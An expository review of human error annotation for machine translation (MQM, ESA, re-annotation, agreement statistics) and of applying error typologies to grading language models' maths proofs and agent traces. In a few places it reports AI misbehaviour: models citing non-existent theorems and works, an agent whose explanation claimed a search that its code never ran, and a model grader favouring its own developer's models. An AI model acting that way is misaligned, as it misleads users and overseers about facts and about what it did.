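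Workers received $40 each for a task that taught them the error categories and tested their knowledge, with a pass mark of 90 out of 100. They then highlighted the shortest stretch of text that contained each error, chose its category and one of three severity levels, and explained what was wrong. Most of the errors they marked were real, but even after this training each worker had only a low to moderate chance of finding any particular error, so the researchers had ten workers mark every paragraph.

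They also compared each worker with the other nine. In the table, precision is the share of the words one worker marked that the others also marked with the same category. Recall is the share of the words the others marked that this worker also marked.

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Off-prompt (irrelevant to the opening sentence or contradicting it) | 0.88 | 0.31 |
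| Bad maths | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Commonsense | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The recall figures understate how well the workers did. Nine people together mark far more text than one person does, and their false alarms count as errors that the tenth worker missed. A worker who highlights the right words but chooses another category also counts as wrong, so the figures combine failures to notice an error with disagreements about its type. But Dou and colleagues had already concluded from their pilot studies that each worker missed many errors, so passing a test on the categories evidently didn't make them thorough.

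Earlier research found that crowd workers could no longer reliably tell GPT-3's text from human writing. Dou and colleagues' workers marked more errors in GPT-3's text than in human text when GPT-3 ran on the researchers' standard settings. Training may have helped them find the difference, but they also had a different task from the earlier workers, and ten of them read each paragraph. When the researchers changed the settings that control how GPT-3 chooses its words, the best version had as few marked errors as the human text.

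### An experiment on training

Researchers did not assign training at random in any of these studies, so the trained annotators may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. To test the effect of training properly, researchers would need to recruit professional translators who have never used MQM and divide them at random into three groups. The first group would learn the typology through definitions, worked examples and feedback, and the second would receive no training. The third would spend as much time as the first marking errors and getting feedback, but without categories, so that researchers could separate the effect of the typology from the effect of practice.

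Everyone would then mark the same texts, in which the researchers had planted realistic errors, such as a missing "not", a wrong date or the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word. The texts would also need segments that several other translators had checked and found correct. Suppose the texts contain 100 planted errors and 200 correct segments, and the untrained translators mark an average of 60 errors and 10 correct segments. If the trained translators mark 75 errors and 12 correct segments, they have become better at noticing errors. If they mark 75 errors but also 50 correct segments, they may just have become more willing to mark anything doubtful.

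To measure agreement on categories and severities, the researchers should compare two annotators only on the planted errors that both marked. Otherwise, annotators who noticed more errors might seem to agree better about how to classify them.

Testing the same people before and after training wouldn't be enough without a comparison group. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports evidence that annotators who review existing marks find errors missed the first time, so people may do better on a second attempt even if they have learned nothing in between.

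The groups would also have to be larger than those in most of these studies. Suppose that the share of errors translators find has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives the number of translators in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 10)² ≈ 35

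Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With only ten translators per group, about as many as in the ESA study, the experiment could reliably detect only improvements of about 19 points or larger.

A company or research group that already trains its annotators could run a simpler version at little extra cost. Everyone would take the course, but a randomly chosen half would mark the test texts before it and the other half after it. The texts could come from the calibration set that the MQM guidelines recommend, as long as the annotators hadn't seen it before.

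## How many errors trained annotators miss, and how far they agree

When researchers plant errors in a text, they can count how many the annotators miss, but ordinary translations have no complete list of errors to check against. Most of the comparisons so far have treated one set of MQM marks as the standard for judging other methods, so the standard omits any error those annotators overlooked. Having someone go over the marked text again is one way to estimate how many errors they overlooked.

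### What a second look finds

For *MQM Re-Annotation*, Parker Riley and others at Google had translators review existing error marks on news texts from WMT's 2023 test set. Three professional translators who regularly work with MQM had already marked each translation. For every document, the researchers picked one of the three at random to review their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Reviewers could delete, change or add marks, and nobody told them whose marks they were reviewing. The table shows what they did for every 100 original marks.

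| | Own marks, English–German | Own marks, Chinese–English | Colleague's marks, English–German | Colleague's marks, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10 | 11 | 21 | 25 |
| Changed | 6 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Kept unchanged | 83 | 81 | 67 | 62 |
| Added | 41 | 30 | 55 | 59 |

For every 100 marks a colleague had made, a Chinese–English reviewer kept about 75 and added 59. By the reviewer's standard, the first annotator had found 75 of 134 errors, or 56%. The same calculation gives 59% for English–German and, when annotators reviewed their own work, 69% for English–German and 75% for Chinese–English. These shares are approximate because the published percentages are averages over reviewers.

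A colleague who adds 59 marks may simply be stricter. Reviews of people's own work are better evidence that annotators overlook errors, because the same person presumably applies much the same standard both times. Someone reviewing a text may still feel obliged to find something, so the first pass may have caught a larger share of the errors than these reviews suggest. The share could also be smaller, because the list leaves out errors that an annotator missed twice.

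Annotators agreed more after the second pass. The researchers compared sets of marks that had no annotator in common, so copying could not raise the agreement. They measured overlap character by character, with half credit where two people marked the same text but gave it different severities. For English–German, the F1 rose from 0.32–0.35 after one pass to 0.38–0.39 after two, and for Chinese–English from 0.31–0.32 to 0.36–0.37. Some of this increase may be chance, since people who mark more text will overlap more often. But annotators also agreed more often on which of two translations of a segment was better, or that they were equal. This agreement rose from 57–58% to 65–66% for English–German and from 53–54% to 57% for Chinese–English.

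Reviewers might also trust existing marks too much. To test this, the researchers planted false errors in one document per language pair. They chose one or two words that none of the three annotators had marked, labelled them as a major error in a random category and mixed them with the real marks. Reviewers left 13% of these false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few reviewers account for much of this. The median reviewer kept 9% and 13.5% respectively, but one English–German reviewer kept 79%. Some of the "false" errors may have been real, since three annotators can overlook many errors, but the random category would rarely have been correct.

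### Agreement on where the errors are

The organisers of WMT's 2021 metrics competition tested agreement between two companies' annotators. Google's translators had already marked errors in the English–German translations of TED talks, and Unbabel had one of its MQM experts mark 5,056 of the same translated segments. The correlation between the two companies' segment scores was only 0.212.

Google and Unbabel use different formulas, which could explain part of this. Freitag and colleagues therefore also labelled every word as inside or outside an error and compared the labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.165, about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. It rose only to 0.2 for segments where both sides had marked an error, so they disagreed about where the errors were as well as whether there were any. Unbabel's annotator was also stricter, leaving 46.9% of the segments unmarked, compared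 with 59.5% for Google's.

Agreement within Google was no better. Several systems had often produced identical translations, and when different Google annotators marked these, their average kappa was 0.21. The low agreement was therefore not mainly due to the two companies' different error categories.

To find out why, the organisers asked another native German speaker to analyse some of the worst cases. They concluded from this analysis that TED talks, once cut into segments, are often ambiguous even in English, so it is unclear what a correct translation would be.

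Freitag and colleagues found it encouraging that the two sets of marks ranked the systems fairly consistently, with the human reference first in both. In the published scores, the two sets order 37 of the 55 pairs formed by the ten machine systems and the reference the same way, a Kendall's tau of 0.35. Most of this agreement arises because both sets put the reference, Facebook-AI and Online-W above everything else. Among the other eight systems they agree on only 11 of 28 pairs, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. One system came fourth with Google's marks and last with Unbabel's. These eight systems were within two points of each other on Unbabel's 100-point scale, so noise could easily reorder them, and the marks don't rank them reliably.

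Newer data are similar. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, researchers at Apple compared the three rounds of human MQM marks on WMT's 2023 test set and had four language models mark the same texts. The table gives F1 scores averaged over English–German and Chinese–English.

| What has to match | Human with human | Language model with human |
|---|---|---|
| Marks overlap by at least one character | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
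| Marks overlap, both major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Marks overlap, both minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Marks overlap, both mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Marks overlap, both omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Marks overlap, both grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Marks overlap, both inappropriate terminology | 0.07 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Marks overlap, both register | 0.00 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 |

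The first row uses a lenient test, in which two marks match if they share a single character. Even so, only about half of the marks match one in the other annotator's set. Annotators agree more on major errors than on minor ones, which is reassuring if the main goal is to find serious mistakes. But the Apple researchers point out that as translations improve, the remaining differences between systems are increasingly minor errors. For rare categories such as register or currency format, agreement is close to zero, so a developer can learn very little from counting those errors.

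Krippendorff's alpha for segment scores was also well below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The Apple researchers doubt that this threshold is realistic for such a subjective task.

The language models usually agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, especially about minor errors. None of the four was among the strongest models by October 2026, and the researchers switched off or limited the reasoning of at least three of them, so stronger models might do better. The models were already useful for checking people's work. In Apple's own data, the two rounds of human marks for English–Hindi and English–Thai agreed no better than chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. This suggests that something went wrong in one of the rounds.

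### Starting from a machine's marks

If people overlook errors, a program could suggest places to look. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tried this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, using ESA on the English–German texts that Kocmi and colleagues had used. The language model GPT-4 first marked possible errors, following a set of instructions called GEMBA. Professional translators then corrected these marks and scored each translation.

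| | ESA | ESA with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Damaged passages marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged copy scored lower than the intact one | 86% | 76% |

GEMBA's marks left out the damage in the damaged copies, so annotators had to notice it themselves. Those who saw GEMBA's marks flagged the damage more often than annotators who saw no suggestions, but their scores reflected it less often.

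GEMBA alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment, so the final 1.63 may mean that annotators accepted most of its marks. Zouhar and colleagues checked for this and found that annotators made as many corrections at the end as at the beginning, so they did not become more trusting with practice. Annotators accepted 84% of the suggestions in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the one just after, which suggests that the machine's failure made them more careful. The researchers also report higher agreement between annotators, but two people who start from the same marks will agree more even if they change nothing.

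Google's researchers ran a similar test in the re-annotation study, with GEMBA and a second program supplying the first marks. Apart from one tie, annotators who started from these marks agreed better with the human-reviewed marks than annotators who started from scratch did. They also needed 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

But Google's annotators treated the machine's marks very differently from the way Zouhar's did. For every 100 machine marks, they deleted 25–29 and added 174–202 of their own. When they worked without suggestions, they marked 2.7 times as many errors as the programs did, whereas the annotators in the ESA study marked less than a third as many as GEMBA. Both studies used professional annotators, the same kind of program and English–German texts from WMT 2023, though Google used only the news texts.

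This matters for Zouhar's suggestion to save money by skipping segments where GEMBA marked no errors. The researchers calculate that this would save up to 24% of the budget and hardly change the ranking of systems. Annotators rarely added anything to these segments, and the researchers take this as evidence that GEMBA finds most errors. Given Google's result, the annotators may instead have marked few errors anyway or relied on GEMBA to find them. Skipping these segments may still be fine for ranking systems, but it would be risky for someone who needs to find every error in a text.

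### Human annotators ranked alongside metrics

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) ranks human raters alongside automatic metrics on several years of WMT data, which WMT itself doesn't usually do. The study uses one set of MQM annotations as the standard and scores the other human ratings as if they came from metrics. No annotator contributed to more than one set, because a person's agreement with themselves would have inflated the human results.

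They measured agreement on both systems and segments. For each pair of systems, they computed a p-value from each set of ratings to express the confidence that one system is better. If the p-value is p₁ for the standard and p₂ for the other set, the pair scores 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. For example, if both sets favour the same system, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.10, the pair scores 0.92. For segments, they counted how often both sets ranked two translations the same way, including ties. The table shows the results, in percent, for the other sets of MQM marks and for one strong metric per test set.

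| Test set | Other MQM marks, systems | Metric, systems | Other MQM marks, segments | Metric, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | 90.4–96.5 | 85.5 (BLEURT-20) | 56.8–58.9 | 51.7 |
| Chinese–English, 2020 | 88.1–92.1 | 67.5 (BLEURT-20) | 52.8–55.7 | 50.1 |
| English–German, 2022 | 92.6–94.5 | 92.3 (MetricX-23-XXL) | 55.6–61.1 | 59.3 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 80.8–87.2 | 87.7 (MetricX-23-XXL) | 47.1–47.6 | 48.4 |
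| English–German, 2023 | 88.9–93.5 | 92.2 (XCOMET-Ensemble) | 46.7–58.4 | 61.0 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 95.2–95.5 | 91.2 (XCOMET-Ensemble) | 51.7–52.9 | 54.6 |

On the 2020 data, people outperformed these metrics at both levels, but on the later test sets the metrics often matched or beat them. Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics now evaluate translations as well as people do. Their segment measure may favour metrics because metric scores can take any value, while human scores come in steps. The 2023 English–German test set had only 145 usable segments. On a 2024 test set, a metric that measured only fluency ranked systems as well as human ESA annotators did, so the test may have been too easy.

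A metric can also score higher than a human annotator by imitating the annotators whose marks serve as the standard. WMT's organisers encouraged this in 2021 by inviting participants to tune their metrics on Google's marks from the year before. A metric that agrees with one group of annotators better than a second group does may have learned the first group's habits, including their mistakes.

By this measure, trained annotators using the same method agreed about 81–97% of the time on systems, but only about 47–61% of the time on pairs of translations of the same segment.

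### Why noisy marks can still rank systems

Annotators who often disagree about segments can still agree about systems, because missing errors need not change which system ranks higher. Suppose that system A makes 2.0 errors per segment and system B makes 2.5. If annotators find 60% of the errors in both, they mark 1.2 per segment for A and 1.5 for B, so A is still ahead by 0.3.

On any one segment, luck matters much more than this gap. Suppose that the difference between the two systems' marks varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 3. If the segments are independent, the standard deviation of the average difference over n segments is 3/√n. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, this gives the following chances of ranking A above B:

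| Segments | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 99.9% |

The annotators are equally careless in every row. Averaging works because their misses affect both systems equally and vary randomly from segment to segment.

Suppose instead that B makes 1.5 ordinary errors per segment, plus 1.0 of a subtle kind that annotators find 10% of the time. B still makes 2.5 errors per segment, but annotators mark only 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 of them, against 1.2 for A. With 1,000 segments, they would rank B, the worse system, first about 98% of the time. Collecting more marks from the same kind of annotator would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

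Apple's data from WMT's 2025 test set contain a real case of such a blind spot, though in language models. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. People gave these translations zero, as the instructions required, and agreed almost perfectly. The models gave them high scores because the meaning was right, so averaging over several models would not have helped. Human annotators could also share blind spots that high agreement wouldn't reveal, for instance if they all follow the same guidelines or start from the same machine's marks.

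Differences in strictness do less harm if each annotator marks every translation of a document. Among Google's English–German annotators in 2020, the strictest took off 23% more points than average and the most lenient 15% fewer. For Chinese–English, the range was from 26% more to 29% fewer. Suppose the strictest English–German annotator had marked only the best machine system, Tohoku, and the most lenient only Online-B, which ranked sixth of the seven machines. Tohoku's penalty would have risen from 2.02 to about 2.5 and Online-B's would have fallen from 2.48 to about 2.1, reversing their order. This couldn't happen in the actual study, because each annotator marked all ten translations.

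In the simulation by Freitag and colleagues, averaging out most of the noise took 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. They aimed for a Kendall's tau of 0.9, which leaves about two of the 45 pairs formed by ten systems in the wrong order. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so needing about four times as many ratings implies that the noise in Chinese–English was about twice as large relative to the differences between systems.

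These figures assume that annotators mark three consecutive sentences per document and that every system's ratings cover the same sentences. With a fixed budget of 900 ratings, three sentences from many documents gave a more accurate ranking than longer passages from fewer documents, presumably because sentences from the same document tend to be similarly difficult. At three sentences per document, 951 ratings require 317 documents and 3,720 require 1,240, far more than the 130 and 155 in the test sets. A project with fewer documents would have to use longer passages or collect several ratings per sentence, and might then need more ratings in total.

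The simulation treats the ranking from all the MQM marks as correct, so researchers can use it to find when the ranking will stop changing, but not whether the annotators all missed the same kinds of error.

### One annotator and one text

Researchers can therefore use trained annotators' marks to rank systems if they collect enough marks and the systems are not too close in quality. One annotator's marks are not enough to certify that a particular text is free of serious errors, because the rankings are reliable only when averaged over many segments, and a single text has few.

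Annotators can disagree completely about even the worst translations. At WMT 2025, two people scored each translation in the ESA language pairs. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) called a translation catastrophic if it scored below 10 out of 100. They then tested how well the second person's scores identified these translations, using the cut-off that gave the highest F1.

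| English into | F1 of the second annotator |
|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.98 |
| Serbian | 0.86 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.78 |
| Icelandic | 0.46 |
| Estonian | 0.24 |
| Russian | 0.13 |

The first three languages had many translations in the wrong language, dialect or script, which are easy to recognise. For Russian, the second annotator did no better than a baseline program that reads only the source text. Lavie and colleagues chose difficult texts for this test set, and catastrophic translations into Russian were probably rare, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. But anyone who relies on a single reader to catch rare catastrophic translations faces the same difficulty.

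Unmarked text can also contain errors. Suppose that 40 of 100 segments contain an error, and that an annotator finds it in 60% of them and never marks a correct segment. The annotator marks 24 segments and leaves 76 unmarked, of which 16, or about one in five, contain an error. If a second annotator checks those 76 and also catches 60% of the errors, about 6 faulty segments remain among 66, or one in ten. But the errors that the first annotator missed are probably harder to find than average. If the second annotator catches only 20% of them, about 13 faulty segments remain among 73, which is still nearly one in five.

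## The case for grading reasoning errors by a typology

A language model's solution to a maths problem has one thing in common with a machine translation: it can read well and still be wrong. Someone who wants to grade reasoning the way Google's annotators graded translations can therefore argue by analogy:

1. Fluent output hides errors from raters who give overall scores.
2. Experts who have to locate and name errors notice more of them.
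3. Language models' reasoning is fluent, and its errors are hard to see.
4. So experts should mark and classify the errors in it.

The translation evidence supports the first premise well for crowd workers, who scored the weakest German system almost as high as a good human translation. The support is much weaker for professional translators, because those who gave plain scores ranked the translations in almost the same order as the error marks did. Mathematicians who grade proofs are more like professional translators than crowd workers, so the premise is weakest for the people who would do the grading if the conclusion were adopted.

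The second premise combines separate claims about expertise, locating errors and naming them. The evidence is strong for expertise and mixed for locating errors. There is hardly any for naming them, since ESA, which has no error categories, ranked systems as well as a second run of MQM did. Nobody has shown directly that experts notice more errors when they have to mark them.

### Are errors in reasoning hard to see?

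The third premise is about language models, so it needs evidence of its own. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Seven evaluators read the solutions. Each was a former national olympiad medallist, or held or was studying for a relevant doctorate. The last two columns of the table cover only problems that ask for a definite final answer.

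| Model | Correct solutions | Correct final answers | Correct solutions among those with a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.8% | 63.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0% | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1 | 1.9% | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 3.3% | 48.3% | 14.3% |

A correct final answer almost never came with a correct argument. The samples behind the last column are probably small, since 12.5% is one in eight and 14.3% is one in seven. The models are also too old for these rates to describe current systems. But the table shows how much a grader can miss by checking only the answer.

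The models were no better at checking solutions. Gemini 2.0 accepted 52% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems in which several language models work together, similarly reports that about 75% of failures produced no error message, only a plausible response that proved unusable on inspection.

In both cases the errors stayed hidden until someone read the output, but they may have been easy for an expert reader to see. Mahdavi and colleagues write that the wrong solutions typically contained "blatantly inaccurate mathematical arguments or statements", which an olympiad medallist would probably notice. If newer models make fewer blatant errors, the remaining ones may be harder for experts to spot, as happened when machine translation improved. This seems to be the best reason to accept the third premise, but it is a prediction about newer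 models that the 2025 data can't confirm.

### What Kreutzer and colleagues borrow from translation

*Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who evaluate multilingual language models face problems that translation researchers have already worked on, such as small test sets, missing significance tests and automatic judges that nobody has checked. According to the paper, translation researchers moved from single scores to error typologies such as MQM.

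Kreutzer and colleagues also offer evidence that overall judgements are becoming less informative. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose a winner, between 27% and 43% of comparisons ended in a tie in 2024, depending on the language. For the six most common languages, the average share of ties rose from 29% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. They suggest that these votes may not be sensitive enough to small differences, or that users may really be uncertain.

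This is weaker support for error marking than it seems. Two answers can be equally good, and ties should become more common as models improve. Error marking also produces ties, because many translations have no marks.

The paper doesn't recommend grading answers with an error typology. The closest of its five recommendations is to supplement automatic scores with qualitative error analysis and breakdowns by category. In one such breakdown, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred Aya Expanse 8B's answers to Qwen2.5 7B's on average, but preferred Qwen's on maths, machine learning and puzzles. The researchers found this by sorting the questions into categories, without marking errors in the answers.

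Kreutzer and colleagues expect that some translation evaluation methods will not transfer to open-ended tasks, because those tasks are more ambiguous. They think maths and coding are closer to translation, since they have tighter criteria and require expert knowledge. If they are right, a proof is a better candidate for an error typology than an essay or a conversation. Their experiments used automatic judges and existing votes, so they don't test this.

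WMT has since begun to evaluate reasoning. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in 30 languages that included linguistic reasoning as well as translation, summarisation and open-ended writing. The human annotations they collected revealed limitations in the automatic evaluation.

### A proof with 39 correct checks

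Suppose a problem asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n, and a language model answers yes in neat paragraphs. Its solution lists the values for n = 1 to 39, from 43 up to 1,601, and correctly shows that each is prime. It also correctly notes that the total is always odd, because n² + n is always even. It then concludes that the pattern holds for every n.

The pattern fails at the next number. Since n² + n equals n × (n + 1), the total for n = 40 is 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41, or 1,681.

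A hurried grader giving this solution an overall score from 0 to 100 might choose 80, because it has 39 correct calculations, a true observation about odd numbers and a clear layout. With a typology, the grader has to decide whether each step is justified. The grader highlights the sentence that extends the pattern to every n, chooses the category "generalising from cases" and marks the error as major.

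The grader can do this without knowing that n = 40 is a counterexample. Mahdavi and colleagues give an example in which the claim is true. A solution claims to prove that 3²ⁿ − 1 is always divisible by 8 by checking n = 1, 2 and 3, which give 8, 80 and 728. A grader who judges solutions by their conclusions would accept this one and reject the one about primes. A grader using a typology would give both the same mark, because the two arguments have the same flaw.

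The scoring formula doesn't carry over as easily, because it would be much too lenient on a proof of something false. Under Google's weights, the solution about primes would lose 5 points out of a possible 25, the same as for translating *Chef* as "chef".

The example also makes the typology look more necessary than it is. Any mathematician knows that 39 cases don't prove a general statement, and would probably score the solution close to zero on a plain scale. An annotator using ESA would highlight the same sentence and mark it as a major error without naming its type. The category helps when someone wants to know how often a model makes this mistake across hundreds of solutions.

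### How experts have classified errors in proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues developed their typology by having the evaluators read solutions from the models and look for recurring faults. It has six categories, which the paper illustrates with short invented solutions:

| Fallacy | What is wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Proof by example | A few cases stand in for a general proof | 3²ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, so it always is |
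| Proposal without verification | The solution suggests a strategy but never shows that it works | Alice wins a number game by keeping Bob "under pressure" |
| Inventing wrong facts | The argument relies on a false or non-existent result | A "Harmonic Square Root Theorem" |
| Begging the question | The argument assumes its conclusion | A proof that √2 is irrational begins by assuming that it is |
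| Solution by trial and error | Guessing produces some answers, but nothing rules out others | Several functions fit an equation, so they must be the only ones |
| Calculation mistake | An error in arithmetic or algebra invalidates the conclusion | Someone squares both sides of an inequality instead of cubing them |

Even people writing about calculation mistakes can overlook one, as happened in the paper's last illustration. The problem is to find the largest possible product of three positive numbers that add up to 6. The answer is 8, from 2 × 2 × 2, but the paper's explanation gives the correct bound as 27, just after working out that 2³ is 8.

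For each solution, an evaluator decided whether it was correct, partially correct or incorrect, and chose one or more fallacies if it wasn't correct. To keep the labels consistent, the team's leader reviewed them and discussed borderline cases separately. This review can make the labels more uniform, but it doesn't measure how often two experts would independently choose the same fallacy.

The order of the steps matters for the argument by analogy. The evaluators reached their verdict before they marked errors, so they didn't calculate it from those errors. They used the typology to describe solutions they had already rejected.

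The typology was informative as a description of the models' errors. Invented facts were the most common fallacy in four of the five models and the second most common in the fifth. Proof by example and trial and error occurred more often in problems with a definite final answer, where a model can find the answer from a few cases and skip the proof. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that rewarding models in training for correct final answers, whatever the reasoning, encourages them to invent facts.

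Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, graded more finely. They had 11 models attempt each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times, which produced 264 solutions. Their four judges had been on their countries' olympiad teams or had reached the final stage of selection. The judges read instructions and practised on three problems from the previous year, and the researchers cleared up some small misunderstandings. Two judges then independently graded each solution from 0 to 7 points.

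For each problem, the judges had a grading scheme that listed the steps of a good solution and the points for each. In the first problem, a solution earned 1 point for a formula for each digit of a number, 3 for transforming it, 2 for a bound and 1 for finishing the proof. An error typology would instead list possible errors. Under a comparable scheme, a grader would give the solution about primes no points because it contains no step towards a counterexample, and wouldn't need to name the fallacy.

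The judges also recorded the first point at which each solution's reasoning failed and put the failure into one of four classes:

- Logic covers fallacies and unjustified leaps.
- Assumption covers unproven or incorrect assumptions.
- Creativity covers strategies that were wrong from the start.
- Algebra and arithmetic covers critical miscalculations.

Logic was the most common class. Petrov's classes are broader than Mahdavi's and divide errors differently. One of Mahdavi's examples is a problem about blocks that each weigh at least 1. The model's solution relies on the claim that if two selections of blocks differ in total weight, they differ by at least 1, which is false for blocks weighing 1 and 1.5. Mahdavi and colleagues classify the claim as an invented fact, but Petrov's judges would presumably have called it an assumption. Nobody can compare the two studies' counts without reclassifying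 the errors.

Some faults didn't fit the four classes well. All four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at the sixth problem cited works that the researchers couldn't find. Another model, QwQ, correctly found that every even number satisfied the fifth problem's conditions, but gave only 2 as its final answer. The judges recorded these faults in separate notes. They evidently didn't need a category to notice them, which counts a little against the idea that experts need a typology to see errors.

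The points gave little information about the weaker models. The best model averaged 12.6 out of 42, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. Of the 66 average scores, one for each model on each problem, 39 round to 0.0. When most solutions get zero, classifying the errors at least shows how they failed. DeepSeek R1, for instance, made more algebraic and arithmetic errors than the others, while its May 2025 update made no critical ones. Error types are probably more useful here than in the WMT rankings, where the scores already separated many of the systems.

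With only 24 solutions per model, the study could separate the top four models from most of the rest but couldn't rank the models within either group. A typology wouldn't make up for so few solutions. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, about 1,500 source texts are usually enough to rank even close translation systems.

Petrov and colleagues also tried language models as graders, giving them the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded solution. The human judges had given o3-mini's solutions an average total of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini itself gave them 19.5 and Claude 3.7 gave them 17.1. Both models rewarded unjustified reasoning despite the detailed instructions. This resembles the finding in translation that graders' skill mattered more than the form of the evaluation, though here the unskilled graders were programs. A newer model, o4-mini, came much closer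 to the judges' scores but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models.

Later work on grading the same olympiad still uses scores. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had experts grade solutions to the 2025 problems to test automatic graders. Their own grader, MABGrader, treats grading as a choice among the possible scores. It beat an earlier grader by 26.4% on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences in score much more than small ones. The experts' grades are the standard, as MQM marks were for translation metrics, and have the same weakness if the experts overlooked an error.

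### How people have classified the failures of agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program interpreter. Its log, or trace, can be far longer than a proof, and researchers have built larger typologies to describe its errors.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems that divide a task among several agents. Six expert annotators helped them study these systems on more than 200 tasks. Their typology, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

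MAST's annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, compared with about 0.2 for error marks in the German TED talks. But they agreed this well after rounds of discussing their disagreements and redefining the categories. They also had to agree on which types of failure occurred in a trace, which is easier than agreeing on which words to mark. The result is good evidence that experts can learn to use a typology of agent failures consistently, though they could all have missed the same failures.

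A language model then labelled all but a small part of the researchers' 1,642 traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when an agent should consult a stronger model, also used a model to apply MAST. Its researchers checked 40 of the traces by hand, and the main label matched in 35 of them (87.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 95%). So a typology that experts develop may soon become a tool for automatic graders, although the analogy with translation is about the benefits of having experts do the marking.

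Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, came closer to MQM's procedure. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces. They recorded each error's location, category, evidence and impact (low, medium or high), and described what was wrong. The categories cover reasoning, planning and the running of the system. In one trace, an agent wrote that it would call its search assistant, but its code only printed the request. Someone who read only the agent's explanation would have thought the search had happened.

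The annotators found errors in 144 of the 148 traces. Of the 841 errors they marked, 353 (42%) were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. About 44% of the errors in the broader category that includes these had a low impact, much like the minor punctuation errors in the German translations. Severity ratings are at least as important as categories for such data, because a simple count would give too much weight to minor formatting errors. Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators on a separate set of 63 traces.

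According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), TRAIL's annotations also score each trace from 1 to 5 for reliability, security, planning, following instructions and overall quality. Deshpande and colleagues used these scores to compare people with language models, which had to find the errors and score the traces themselves. The table shows results for two of the models on traces from GAIA, a set of research questions.

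| Model | Correlation with people's overall scores | Errors matched in both place and category |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.738 | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.462 | 18.3% |

Claude's overall scores were closer to human scores, but Gemini was almost four times as good at matching the errors people had marked. A grader can therefore give reasonable overall scores while missing errors that people found. This supports asking graders to mark errors when someone needs to know what the errors are. It doesn't show that marking errors would improve the overall scores, and human graders may not behave like these models.

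### Typed grading and overall scoring by the same experts

If categories help experts judge reasoning, experts should judge the same solutions more accurately when they classify errors than when they give only an overall score. Google made this kind of comparison for translation by collecting both MQM marks and plain scores from professionals. None of the studies of proofs and agents described here set out to compare the two methods.

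Some of them came close. The judges in *Proof or Bluff?* gave the same solutions both points and classes of error, but in a single grading process, and the paper didn't compare the two as methods. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, the evaluators gave their verdicts before choosing a fallacy, but they already knew the categories and may have been looking for them. TRAIL has both error marks and overall scores, which could be checked to see whether they rank the traces alike. But if the annotators scored a trace after marking its errors, the score would already reflect the marks, as it does in ESA.

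*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a design closer to the comparison. Three annotators examined each of 200 failed runs of systems in which agents debate a question. They described what had gone wrong in their own words before seeing the typology, then chose every label from it that applied.

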